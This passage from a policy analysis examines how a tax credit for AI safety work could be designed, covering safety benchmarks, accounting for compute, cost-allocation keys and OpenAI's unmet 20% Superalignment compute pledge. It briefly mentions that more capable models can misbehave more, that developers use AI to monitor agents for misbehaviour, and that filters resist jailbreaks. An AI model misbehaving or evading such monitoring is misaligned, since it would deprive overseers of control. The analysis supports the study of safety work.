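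Newer benchmarks mostly show that greater capability alone does little to improve safety. *PropensityBench*, which measures models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the Arena ratings. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models and found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the average harm score, where higher is safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

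These results are compatible with the 2024 findings of Ren and colleagues, who found high correlations mostly in tests of knowledge and general helpfulness. The newer benchmarks test how models behave, so a better score on them is less likely to be merely a by-product of a larger model.

Safety is difficult to measure consistently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks. Unlike capability benchmarks, safety benchmarks with the same label don't tend to rank models in a similar order, perhaps because many safety concepts have several dimensions. Wang and colleagues ran up to 22 models through four tests of AI agents. On one test, a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would have scored 0.690, higher than five real models.

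They also found large differences in safety between models with similar knowledge. Amazon's Nova Lite and Mistral Large scored 42% and 44% on GPQA, but 0.76 and 0.24 for safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Something other than knowledge, possibly safety training, produced that gap. But Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, had the highest safety score, 0.89, and an agent that lacks the skill to finish a harmful task also scores as safe. If a subsidy office let developers choose their own benchmark, it would pay many of them for picking a favorable one.

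### Three tests for a subsidy

Officials could judge a project by its purpose, using records made at the time, such as the request for chips. American judges do something similar when they check a research claim against old feed recipes. This works when a project has one purpose, but if it has two, the records will show both. Once developers know about the subsidy, their staff will list the safety purpose first.

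A second test is whether the firm would have done the work anyway, since subsidizing it would then add no new work. Published plans offer some evidence. Anthropic announced its red-teaming goal and deadline in February 2026, so a credit introduced that summer would have paid for work it already intended to do. But plans aren't always reliable. Arbel writes that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its safety team but gave it only 1% to 2%. Developers would also stop publishing plans if doing so cost them money.

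The third test is whether the work improves safety by more than its gain in general capability would predict. Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point of capability comes with half a point on a safety measure. A larger training run that adds 20 points of capability and 10 of safety only matches that trend. A new training method that adds 4 points of capability and 10 of safety exceeds it by 8 points of safety. To apply the test fairly, officials would need results for the same model with and without the new method.

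In the table, "yes" favours paying the subsidy.

| Technique | Is safety the main purpose? | Would the firm skip it without a subsidy? | Does it improve safety beyond general capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Unclear | No | In parts, such as learning to refuse |
| Reducing false statements | Unclear | No for accuracy, perhaps for honesty | No for accuracy, perhaps for honesty |
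| Filters against misuse | Yes | No for basic filters, perhaps for stronger ones | Yes |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Yes for dangerous behaviour, no for product scores | Perhaps | Not directly, because a test doesn't change the model |
| Interpretability | Usually | No for monitors already in use, probably for basic research | Unproven |

The tests conflict most over basic filters and basic interpretability research. Filters exist to prevent harm, and larger models don't automatically resist jailbreaks better, but developers already run filters, so a subsidy may have little effect. Two leading teams have moved from basic interpretability research to work with quicker results, so a subsidy might well change what they do, but nobody could show within a tax year that the research had made a model safer.

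Evaluations fit the third test badly. A good evaluation may show that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, and a rule that pays only for better scores would penalise the team that found this. Officials would fund almost nothing in the table if they required a clear yes on all three tests, but most of it if they required only one.

### Strict and loose rules

A strict rule would exclude any work that also helps sales, but a modest credit has most of its effect on that kind of work. A 25% credit cuts the cost of a $10 million project to $7.5 million. A developer that expects the project to bring in $4 million will still refuse it, and one that expects $12 million would have paid for it without help. The credit changes the decision only when the expected return is between $7.5 million and $10 million.

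A hypothetical developer is considering ten safety projects that cost $10 million each and would be worth $2, $4, $6, $8, $9, $11, $13, $15, $17 and $20 million to it, mostly through sales. Without a credit, it funds the five worth more than $10 million. A 25% credit on every project adds the two worth $8 million and $9 million. The state then pays $17.5 million in credits on seven projects and gets $20 million of new safety work, or about 88 cents per extra dollar. If the rules exclude any project worth more than $5 million to the developer, only the first two can qualify. The developer funds neither of them even with the credit, so the state pays nothing and the credit adds no safety work.

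Developers also do safety work for reasons other than profit, so some projects that would add few sales may be close to going ahead too. A credit could be enough to make those happen, even under the strict rule.

Under the loose rule, by contrast, $12.5 million of the $17.5 million goes to projects the developer would have funded anyway. Suppose the developer also has 20 ordinary product projects of the same size, all profitable, that it can honestly describe as making the model more reliable. The state would then pay $67.5 million for the same $20 million of new work, or $3.38 per extra dollar. This would cost the state as much as widespread relabeling, even though no one has lied.

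Some argue that commercially useful safety work deserves support because it spreads. Arbel's example is Volvo, which in 1959 let competitors use its three-point seat belt, nine years before American law required seat belts in new cars. Ford had offered belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained little from it, and the industry had concluded that safety didn't sell. Arbel thinks Volvo understood its customers better. He expects smaller AI developers to copy the leading developers' safety practices when the leaders compete publicly on safety.

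But Arbel points out that a company whose safety methods give it an advantage has a reason to keep them secret. Volvo's seat belt spread quickly because Volvo gave the design away. He suggests that developers could license such methods to competitors on fair terms and for modest royalties.

A credit could use the same principle and pay more for methods that a developer shares. That would direct money towards the spillovers that justify a research subsidy. Officials can also check whether a method is public more easily than they can establish a motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for instance, released their training code and versions of their tool for popular open models. Filters are harder to share, because full details could help attackers get around them. Zhang and colleagues published their method and results, but only an illustrative version of the instruction that Claude receives.

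## How AI companies' accounts classify compute

A tax official who can't tell from a technique whether it is safety work might turn to the developer's audited accounts. Auditors have checked the totals, but the accounts sort spending by type or by broad function. The same cluster of chips may train a new model on Monday, answer paying customers on Tuesday and serve free users on Wednesday, and accounting rules leave the company some choice about where to report each day's cost.

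### The lines of an income statement

An income statement starts with revenue and subtracts expenses. The first expense is cost of revenue, which is what the company spends to deliver what it sold, such as the compute used to serve paying customers. Revenue minus this cost is gross profit, and gross profit as a share of revenue is the gross margin. The statement then subtracts research and development, which usually includes the cost of training, and sales and marketing, which may include free use if the company sees free users as future customers. Moving a cost between these lines can change the gross margin or the reported research spending, but not the operating profit.

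A developer that rents chips by the hour reports the cost as it uses them. A developer that buys chips capitalises them, recording them as an asset and spreading the cost over the years it expects to use them. Chips that cost $10 billion and last five years add $2 billion of depreciation a year, which the company divides among the same expense lines according to how it used the chips.

Anthropic has mostly paid to use other companies' equipment. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. It now plans to buy some chips itself, so more of its compute costs will appear on the income statement as depreciation.

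### The American rules

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for American companies. Its 1974 standard on research defines research as a planned search for new knowledge, and development as turning that knowledge into a new or much improved product or process. Companies must report these costs as an expense when they incur them, except for equipment with other possible uses. They capitalise that equipment, and its depreciation counts as a research cost while researchers use it. Routine improvement of existing products, quality control and market research don't count as research or development. A company must disclose its total research expense for each year, however it lays out its income statement.

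The rules on internal-use software, which generally cover programs that customers use online, can instead require a company to capitalise development costs. Under the older version, this depended on the stage a project had reached, but FASB dropped the stages in September 2025. Under the new version, a company starts to capitalise once management has committed the money and the company will probably complete the software and use it as intended. It can't do so until coding and testing have resolved any uncertainty about novel or unproven features. As issued, the change applies to financial years that begin after December 15, 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier. A training run with a new method would normally still be an expense, but a developer could argue that repeating a proven method involves no such uncertainty.

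A separate FASB rule, issued in November 2024, applies to financial years that begin after December 15, 2026. It requires listed companies to show, in a note to the accounts, how much of each main expense line consists of employee pay, depreciation and a few other specified categories, and to describe the rest in words. Payments for cloud computing would mostly fall into the rest, so a developer that buys its chips will have to disclose more about its compute than one that rents them. But the note will show only how much depreciation each line contains, not which projects used the chips.

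None of these rules assigns free use to a particular line. A company can classify it as marketing on the grounds that its main purpose is to attract subscribers. The case for counting it as cost of revenue is stronger when free users bring in money themselves. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic has pledged not to put them in Claude.

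### An invented example

An imaginary developer has $8 billion in revenue and spends $10 billion on compute: $5 billion on training, $2 billion on paid use and $3 billion on free use. The table leaves out the developer's other costs and shows four ways to report the same year, in billions of dollars.

| Treatment of free use | Cost of revenue | Research | Marketing | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
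| All marketing | 2 | 5 | 3 | 75% |
| All cost of revenue | 5 | 5 | 0 | 37.5% |
| $1 billion research, the rest marketing | 2 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| $1 billion research, the rest cost of revenue | 4 | 6 | 0 | 50% |

The developer loses $2 billion in every row. In the last two rows, it describes a third of its free use as gathering data for research, because the conversations reveal the model's mistakes and supply training material. Reported research rises by 20%, from $5 billion to $6 billion, although the chips did the same work. If the developer previously counted free use as a cost of revenue, its gross margin also rises by 12.5 percentage points.

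The description may be partly true. The best test is whether the company would have served those users even if it had learned nothing from them. If so, only the extra cost of collecting and studying the conversations is research, and that would usually be far less than $1 billion. But the judge in the George's chicken case allowed the full cost of feed for birds that the company would have raised anyway, so a developer could find some support for claiming more.

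Capitalising the training cost would change the profit as well. If the developer spread the $5 billion evenly over two years, only $2.5 billion would count as an expense this year, and the $2 billion loss would become a profit of $0.5 billion. To justify that, management would have to argue that little technical uncertainty remained, which would weaken a research credit claim.

### What the developers disclose

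Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on October 26, 2026, and amended the filing on November 2. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra puts the third quarter at $9.863 billion, which brings the nine-month total to $18.808 billion. Neither source divides the expense into training, paid use and free use.

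Anthropic divides its revenue by this expense to get a ratio it calls compute efficiency. The ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter and 1.72 in the third, when Anthropic paid more for short-term capacity. Sacra notes that the expense covers more than serving customers, so the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin. It does imply a minimum margin, before any other costs of serving customers, of about 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Those figures treat all the compute as a cost of revenue, so excluding any compute used for training would raise them.

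Outside estimates vary widely for this reason. Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) inferred a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. Compute took 48% of revenue that quarter, leaving 52%, so the estimate can be right only if Anthropic also had about $0.9 billion of other costs of revenue. Palazzolo uses a margin of 85% in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. That figure must leave out most of the compute, which rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter.

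How Anthropic reports sales through cloud companies also affects its gross margin. It counts the full price the customer pays as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which was written before the filing was public. American accounting rules also permit a company to report only its own share as revenue. If a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $25, and answering the requests takes $40 of compute, Anthropic's method gives a gross margin of 60%. The alternative gives $75 of revenue and a gross margin of 47%. Either way, $35 is left after the cloud company's share and compute.

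Outsiders know about OpenAI's accounts mainly from the press. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, described the company's audited 2025 statements, which the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, and close to half of the $34 billion it spent, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, but the supplier's name doesn't show whether the compute was used to train models or to serve customers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported that revenue reached about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 while adjusted losses widened.

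Larger companies report compute under other line items. Amazon's annual report for 2024 put the cost of the data centres that serve its paying cloud customers under "technology and infrastructure", together with research staff, rather than under cost of sales. Alphabet's report for the same year put the cost of developing its general AI models in a group-wide category, not in the results of its advertising or cloud businesses. An official therefore could not directly compare the research spending or margins that these four developers report.

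### Why managers care about the line

When managers move costs to the lines that investors prefer, without changing total profit, accounting researchers call it classification shifting.

Sarah McVay (2006), in *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting*, tested whether managers of listed American firms moved ordinary running costs into "special items", one-off charges such as restructuring costs that investors tend to disregard. She predicted each firm's core earnings, meaning its profit before such charges, from its earlier results and other accounting data. Firms with larger special items had higher core earnings than predicted that year, and the difference disappeared the year after. The pattern was stronger where shifting helped a firm meet analysts' forecasts.

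Her prediction used accounting adjustments from the same year, which special items can also affect, so the method itself could have produced part of the pattern. Fan, Barua and colleagues (2010) left out those adjustments and used quarterly data. They still found shifting, mostly in the fourth quarter, when a firm knows how far it is from its annual target.

These studies concern special items, not compute, and they infer shifting from averages without identifying any particular firm that did it. But AI developers have a clear incentive to shift costs. PitchBook calculated that investors' $965 billion valuation of Anthropic in May required a gross margin of 40% to 50%, and that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81%, or at least $675 billion. A 25% safety credit on $1 billion of relabeled compute would be worth $250 million.

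AI companies have an incentive to report compute as research rather than as a cost of revenue in both their accounts and their tax returns, so comparing the two would reveal little.

### Why the accounts don't settle a tax claim

The accounting definition of research resembles the tax definition but is broader in some respects and narrower in others. A developer's reported research expense includes foreign research and depreciation on its own chips, which the American credit excludes, and the accounting rules have no equivalent of the 80% rule on experimentation. Software costs that a company capitalises as an asset are left out of research expense, but the company may still be able to claim some of them for the credit.

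Since 2017 the IRS has let many large companies start from the research expense in their audited accounts, make a set list of adjustments, and claim the result without proving that each project qualifies. This saves work for the companies and the IRS, but an inflated research figure in the accounts can carry over into the tax claim.

Accounting standards would provide no such help with a safety credit, because none defines safety research or requires a company to report it separately. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a corporate structure consistent with the company's commitment to safety. Investors can check that structure in the legal documents, but they can't find a standard line for safety spending. Any developer that published such a figure would have to write its own definition and decide how to split its research compute by purpose.

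### What auditors check

Auditors give an opinion on whether the accounts as a whole are fair "in all material respects". For compute, they can match the expense to contracts, invoices and payments, confirm that it falls in the right year, and test the system that records how the company used its chips. They also check that the company's method of classifying costs fits the rules, and that the company applies it consistently or explains any change.

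Management chooses how to classify compute. Where the rules allow the cost of serving free users to go on more than one expense line, auditors can't insist on the line that gives the lower margin. They can question an unreasonable measure for dividing a shared cluster's costs, but reasonable measures may give quite different results. Auditors also rely heavily on the company's engineers to explain what a computing job was for.

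Auditors may disregard small errors in how expenses are classified. If the imaginary developer's auditors ignored mistakes below 1% of its $10 billion in expenses, the threshold would be $100 million. The $60 million of ordinary work that the developer in the earlier example relabeled as safety would fall below that threshold, even if the accounts had a line for safety. The accounts have no such line, so auditors have no safety total to test. If a company gives one elsewhere in its annual report, auditors check whether it contradicts the accounts but don't verify it.

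## Dividing shared compute, staff and infrastructure between safety and capabilities

The audited accounts contain no safety total, so a developer that claims a safety subsidy has to work one out from its own records by deciding how much of the cost of each shared cluster, engineer or building to charge to safety. Accountants call the measure used for the split, such as chip-hours or headcount, an allocation key. In the example below, claims for the same work differ by a factor of 16 depending on the method chosen.

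### Direct, shared and joint costs

A direct cost belongs to one activity. If a safety researcher uses 100 chips for an afternoon to test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, the whole cost of that afternoon is a safety cost.

A shared cost serves several activities, and the company can measure how much each one used. For example, the technicians who keep a cluster running work for every team, but the company can divide their pay among the teams in proportion to the chip-hours each used (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour).

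A joint cost is the cost of a single process that yields several products. For example, a sheep farmer can't say how much of the grass went into the wool and how much into the meat. The cost of a pretraining run is joint because the run yields both the model the developer sells and the model its safety staff study. Measuring compute more precisely wouldn't help divide the cost, since every chip-hour contributed to both.

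### One cluster and five claims

A hypothetical developer spends $1 billion a year on a computing cluster. The safety team's jobs use 3% of its capacity, and safety training and tests run by product teams use 5%. Pretraining uses 40%, and everything else, from product experiments to answering customers' queries, uses 52%.

| Method | Calculation ($ million) | Claimed safety spending ($ million) | Credit at 25% ($ million) |
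|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the safety team's jobs | 30 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Also trace product teams' safety jobs | 30 + 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Headcount | 12% of 1,000 | 120 | 30 |
| Add a proportional share of pretraining | 80 + 13.3% of 400 | 133 | 33 |
| Treat all pretraining as a necessary input | 80 + 400 | 480 | 120 |

Tracing relies on the cluster's scheduling software, which can record the team behind each job, and on time records for staff. The headcount method assumes that the safety team, with 12% of the technical staff, also uses 12% of the cluster. For the proportional share, the developer charges 13.3% of pretraining to safety because safety jobs make up $80 million of the $600 million it spends outside pretraining.

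Another approach is incremental cost, meaning what the developer would save if the safety work stopped. Here that is $80 million at most, because the developer would still pretrain the model it sells. If it has leased the chips for several years, it would save no cash and would use them for other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes such a reallocation after the company restricted experiments on its Astra model in August. Within a week, Astra's chip allocation in the affected training work fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of the reduction went to other models. The useful measure is therefore the cost of the chip-hours safety work uses, not the change in the developer's bill.

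The $480 million figure also has a rationale, since the safety work would cost that much if the developer had no product and had to pretrain a model just to study it. Any figure between $80 million and $480 million covers at least what the safety work adds to the developer's bill and no more than the work would cost alone. The cluster's records can't show which figure in that range is right.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that pretraining uses 40% of the invented cluster. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. If pretraining used 10% of the cluster and the other 30% counted as ordinary work, the proportional method would give $89 million and the largest claim would be $180 million. A developer using either method would therefore want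 to count preparatory experiments as pretraining.

The developer also chooses which costs to divide. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's 2025 compute spending was $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. A 12% headcount key would allocate $492 million to safety if applied to training alone, and $816 million if applied to both. The developer must decide whether to include idle chips, too. If a tenth of the hypothetical cluster stood idle all year and the developer spread that cost over the jobs that did run, the smallest claim would rise from $30 million to $33 million.

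OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the proportions in the table applied to that spending, its credit would be between $375 million and $6 billion.

### What research credit rules accept

The American research credit mostly relies on tracing spending to research. Under the regulation in the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, a firm multiplies an employee's yearly wages by the share of her working time spent on qualifying research, unless it can show that another method is more appropriate. If the share reaches 80%, all her wages count.

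The regulation excludes most overhead. A clerk who compiles research data counts as direct support, but the janitor who cleans the laboratory and the accountant who tracks its costs don't. Ordinary electricity is also overhead, so a firm can claim the power for a laser only if it shows that the research required extraordinary additional consumption. A safety credit with the same rules would not allow the headcount key, which assigns safety a share of every resource's cost whether or not safety work used the resource.

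Courts have also ruled on research that uses the same materials as production. In 1994 and 1995 the chemical company Union Carbide ran research projects at two Louisiana plants that were making products for sale, and it claimed the cost of all the supplies used in production. According to Justia's *Union Carbide Corp. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2012), the Tax Court allowed only the additional supplies that the research required, and the appeals court agreed. The rejected costs were for raw materials that "would have been purchased regardless", in the Tax Court's words as quoted by Tax Notes. The Tax Court examined about $55 million of the claimed spending and accepted $1,045, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq.

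By that reasoning, the hypothetical developer couldn't claim any of its $400 million of pretraining, because it would have pretrained the model anyway. It might cite the George's case, in which the judge allowed the full cost of the feed because the birds were themselves the experiment. But a pretraining run can be an experiment on something other than safety. If the developer wanted to test whether removing texts about pathogens makes a model safer, the filtering would be a safety cost, but the rest of the run would still produce the model it meant to sell.

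The Union Carbide rule remains contentious. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that the company had to run its plants for long periods to test the improvements, so the plain words of the law covered all the raw materials. One appeals judge thought Congress might have intended that result but had not written the law carefully enough to achieve it, according to International Tax Review's *Manufacturers hit by US ruling in Union Carbide R&D case*. The article also quotes a critic who said the company should have made a good-faith effort to separate research supplies from production costs. An AI developer could make nearly the same argument as the Chamber, since nobody can study an advanced model until someone has trained it.

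### What grant rules accept

The rules for US federal grants are looser about shared work. Under *Cost Principles* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of those rules, a grant bears costs in proportion to the benefit it receives. When a cost serves several projects, the recipient must divide it by those proportions if it can work them out without undue effort. If the work is too interrelated for that, the recipient may use "any reasonable documented basis". A proportional share of pretraining could pass this test, and perhaps the headcount key could too.

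Other rules limit abuse of this freedom. A recipient must treat the same kind of cost consistently, so it can't charge a cost directly to a grant and also recover it through overhead. It must also assign a share of overhead to activities the grant doesn't cover. Pay records must cover all of an employee's work, and advance budget estimates aren't enough on their own. An official signs the financial reports and risks criminal penalties if they are false.

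The rules make an exception for universities. They accept that teaching, research and administration are often "inextricably intermingled", and they don't require academics to divide their time precisely. AI developers could ask for the same exception with some justification, but they would have far more to gain from it, because they could reclassify part of the cost of a pretraining run as safety work, while a professor who overstates her research hours reclassifies only part of one salary.

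Universities cover overhead that they can't trace to a particular project, such as building maintenance and administrative support, by adding a negotiated percentage to their direct costs. At a rate of 50%, a university receives up to 50 cents for each eligible dollar of direct cost. *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that some universities have rates of 60% or more. A recipient without a negotiated rate may add up to 15% without documenting it. A 15% rate would add $12 million to the invented developer's $80 million of traced safety work. A 60% rate would add $48 million, almost as much as the proportional share of pretraining.

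These percentages have caused a long dispute. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health announced a 15% cap on every institution's rate, and three other agencies followed. Courts blocked the caps, and Congress wrote the existing system into its spending laws for 2026. In August 2026 a judge ordered the government to pay more than $450,000 towards the legal costs of a university association that had defeated the Pentagon's cap, according to *US must pay university group's legal fees* (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026).

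The White House has since proposed a rule that would keep the rates but favor applicants with lower ones, "all else being equal". It would also stop grants from covering journal subscriptions and some other costs without prior approval. Knott's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that the White House can't finalise the rule before mid-December. Congress's block expires on December 11, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from an association of biologists.

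A flat percentage is simple and hard to inflate, because a firm can increase the amount only by increasing its direct costs. It is also unfair to institutions with expensive buildings and equipment, which is why universities resisted the cap. Some of that unfairness could be easier to accept in a safety credit, because the credit is meant to encourage extra work and doesn't have to reimburse the full cost of a project.

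### Cost sharing within corporate groups

Multinational companies face a similar problem when a parent and its foreign subsidiary fund research together. Under American tax rules, each pays in proportion to the benefit it reasonably expects. If a subsidiary expects to make 40% of a model's sales, it pays 40% of the development cost. The group has a reason to understate the subsidiary's share, because each dollar of cost left with the parent reduces taxable profit in the United States.

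Benefit is a poor basis for dividing shared costs between safety and capabilities. A developer that measured benefit by expected sales would charge almost all of pretraining to the product and assign about $80 million to safety, the same as under the incremental cost method. Measuring benefit by harm prevented could justify nearly any number.

Groups and tax authorities also argue over what belongs in the shared total. The chipmaker Altera left employees' stock options out of the costs it shared with a Cayman Islands subsidiary, and in 2019 the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the rule that required it to include them. Equity matters even more at AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *Can Soaring Tech Salaries Still Qualify for R&D Tax Credits?* (2026) reports that pay for their elite engineers has reached seven or even nine figures and that IRS examiners are already targeting such pay.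 A researcher with a $20 million package who spends a tenth of her time advising the safety team would add $2 million to a claim, as much as five full-time engineers on $400,000 each.

### When AI agents do the research

Timesheets and headcount measure only the work people do. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. By November some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A researcher paid $500,000 a year costs about $2,000 per working day, so for heavy users the computing now costs more than the wage.

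If a researcher spends ten minutes telling a group of agents to test a misuse filter and the rest of her day on a coding product, her timesheet shows 2% safety work, though the agents may test the filter for the next 20 hours. Headcount can instead overstate the share of safety work. Suppose 12 of 100 researchers work on safety and each runs one agent-workday a day, while the whole group averages 3.1. Counting both human and agent workdays, the safety team accounts for 24 of 410, or 6%, while an allocation by headcount would assign it 12%.

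Accountants have begun to argue over what this means for the general research credit. Weaver's *When the Robot Writes the Code, Who Gets the Credit?* considers whether an engineer's work still qualifies when AI writes the code. Aprio's *Does Your AI Spend Qualify for the R&D Tax Credit?* argues that a firm can claim part of its AI computing if it ties the spending firmly to specific qualifying research.

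Agent logs can provide that tie by recording, as the work happens, the instruction an agent received, the tokens it used and the jobs it launched. If a log begins with a request to find out why the model's coding scores fell, it is hard to present the job later as safety research.

But the logs aren't sorted by purpose. OpenAI classified its agents' tokens with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Under this scheme, testing a model for deception and testing it for sales both count as running an evaluation. A safety credit would need a separate label for purpose, which someone at the developer would have to assign. A manager could also easily add a sentence about safety to the standard instructions that every agent receives, and it would appear in millions of records.

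A safety credit also needs a rule for pricing an agent's work. OpenAI's figures use the prices it charges customers. If a developer charges $600 for work that costs it $300 to run, a claim at list prices would be twice the actual cost. Grant rules bar recipients from keeping a profit unless the award allows it, and a safety credit could likewise count only what the developer paid.

Spending on monitoring AI agents is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities. Developers use AI to watch their agents for misbehaviour. OpenAI put the cost at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, with large variation between workloads, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. At that rate, a developer that runs $200 million of product agents would spend $40 million on monitoring them, more than the hypothetical safety team's entire $30 million. This is a real safety cost, which the developer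 would save if it stopped monitoring. But the cost grows automatically with capabilities work, so a 25% credit on monitoring amounts to a 5% discount on the agents.

### Which key is hardest to manipulate

Headcount is easy to check against payroll, but a small change to the organisation chart can add a lot to the claim. If the invented developer has 500 technical staff, moving five product engineers to the safety team adds $10 million to the claim and $2.5 million to the credit, or $500,000 of credit per engineer, even if they keep doing the same work.

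Counting a proportional share of pretraining as safety spending increases the reward for false labels. Each dollar of computing that the developer relabels as safety brings in 67 cents of pretraining as well, so the reward rises from 25 cents to about 42 cents. The proportional share also subsidises scale, because spending another $100 million on pretraining would raise the credit by $3.3 million even if nothing else changed. If the rules treated all pretraining as a necessary input, the credit would rise by $25 million, and the state would pay a quarter of the cost of making the model more capable.

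The hardest method to manipulate is probably to trace chip-hours job by job, leave out pretraining and add a small flat percentage for infrastructure. With a 15% addition, the invented developer would claim $92 million and receive $23 million. Developers already need records of who used which chips, because teams compete for them, and the jobs' total hours can't exceed the cluster's capacity. The developer can only inflate the claim by mislabeling real jobs, which earns it about 29 cents per mislabeled dollar.

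Developers can produce such records by purpose when they want to. OpenAI reports that most of the chip time its Astra-class training experiments used between July 20 and August 6 went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. That statement depends on the company's account of what it intended, and people disagree about which techniques count as safety work. Tracing by team would avoid some of these judgments, but it would cut the traced total by $50 million, to $30 million. It would also penalise a developer that puts safety specialists in its product teams, and the developer could recover the $50 million by moving those teams' safety jobs to the safety department.

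Chip-hours also undercount research that needs little computing. A researcher who spends a year on a mathematical argument about why a training method fails may use almost none, so a credit would still need staff time records and a limit on the pay that counts. Excluding pretraining would also be wrong for a non-profit laboratory that trains a model only to study it. That training run wouldn't take place without the safety research, so it is a direct cost, and the laboratory could claim all of it under the same incremental test that excludes the commercial developer's $400 million.

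## Checking what a developer says it spent on safety

Tracing chip-hours job by job makes it hard for a developer to inflate its safety spending, but only if someone outside the company can inspect the records. So far, developers have mostly announced figures that outsiders could not check, the best known being OpenAI's promise to devote a fifth of its compute to safety.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

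In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. It called the team its main research bet but expected many teams to contribute.

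The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a report for Fortune, cites half a dozen people familiar with its work, who all said it never got close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but these people said executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team of about 25 published some research, but the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its members. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI described this as moving them into its broader research arm instead of keeping them isolated.

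Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about whether the shortage had existed from the start or worsened after the board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. But Leike complained publicly about compute, so the central claim is fairly well supported.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model. In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment over several years, and NDTV quotes a post in which Altman applied it to "safety efforts across the entire company".

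Altman's wording was broader than the original promise, because under it the company could also count its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to those efforts.

Arbel's figure, that OpenAI gave the team only 1% to 2%, probably comes from a New Yorker investigation published earlier the same month, April 2026. According to Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, the investigation reported that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's 2024 article includes the same numbers, but only as one person's example of how OpenAI might have spread the pledge over four years. Neither Arbel nor Tech Brew explains what the 1% to 2% is a share of.

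### What 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Other people applied the 20% to different totals. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating a fifth of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy. The senators referred to 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its memo proposing a safety tax credit, referred to 20% of the company's compute budget. A fifth of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026 would be about $10 billion.

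The choice matters because OpenAI grew so fast. Epoch AI estimates that its capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. The table applies four readings of the pledge to these estimates.

| What OpenAI owed to safety | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Share of its 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all its compute, every year | 77,200 | 340,000 | 20% |
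| 20% of its 2023 compute, every year | 20,600 | 20,600 | 1.2% |
| 5% of its 2023 compute, every year | 5,150 | 5,150 | 0.3% |
| 1% of its 2023 compute until the last year, then the rest | 1,030 | 1,030 | Under 0.1% |

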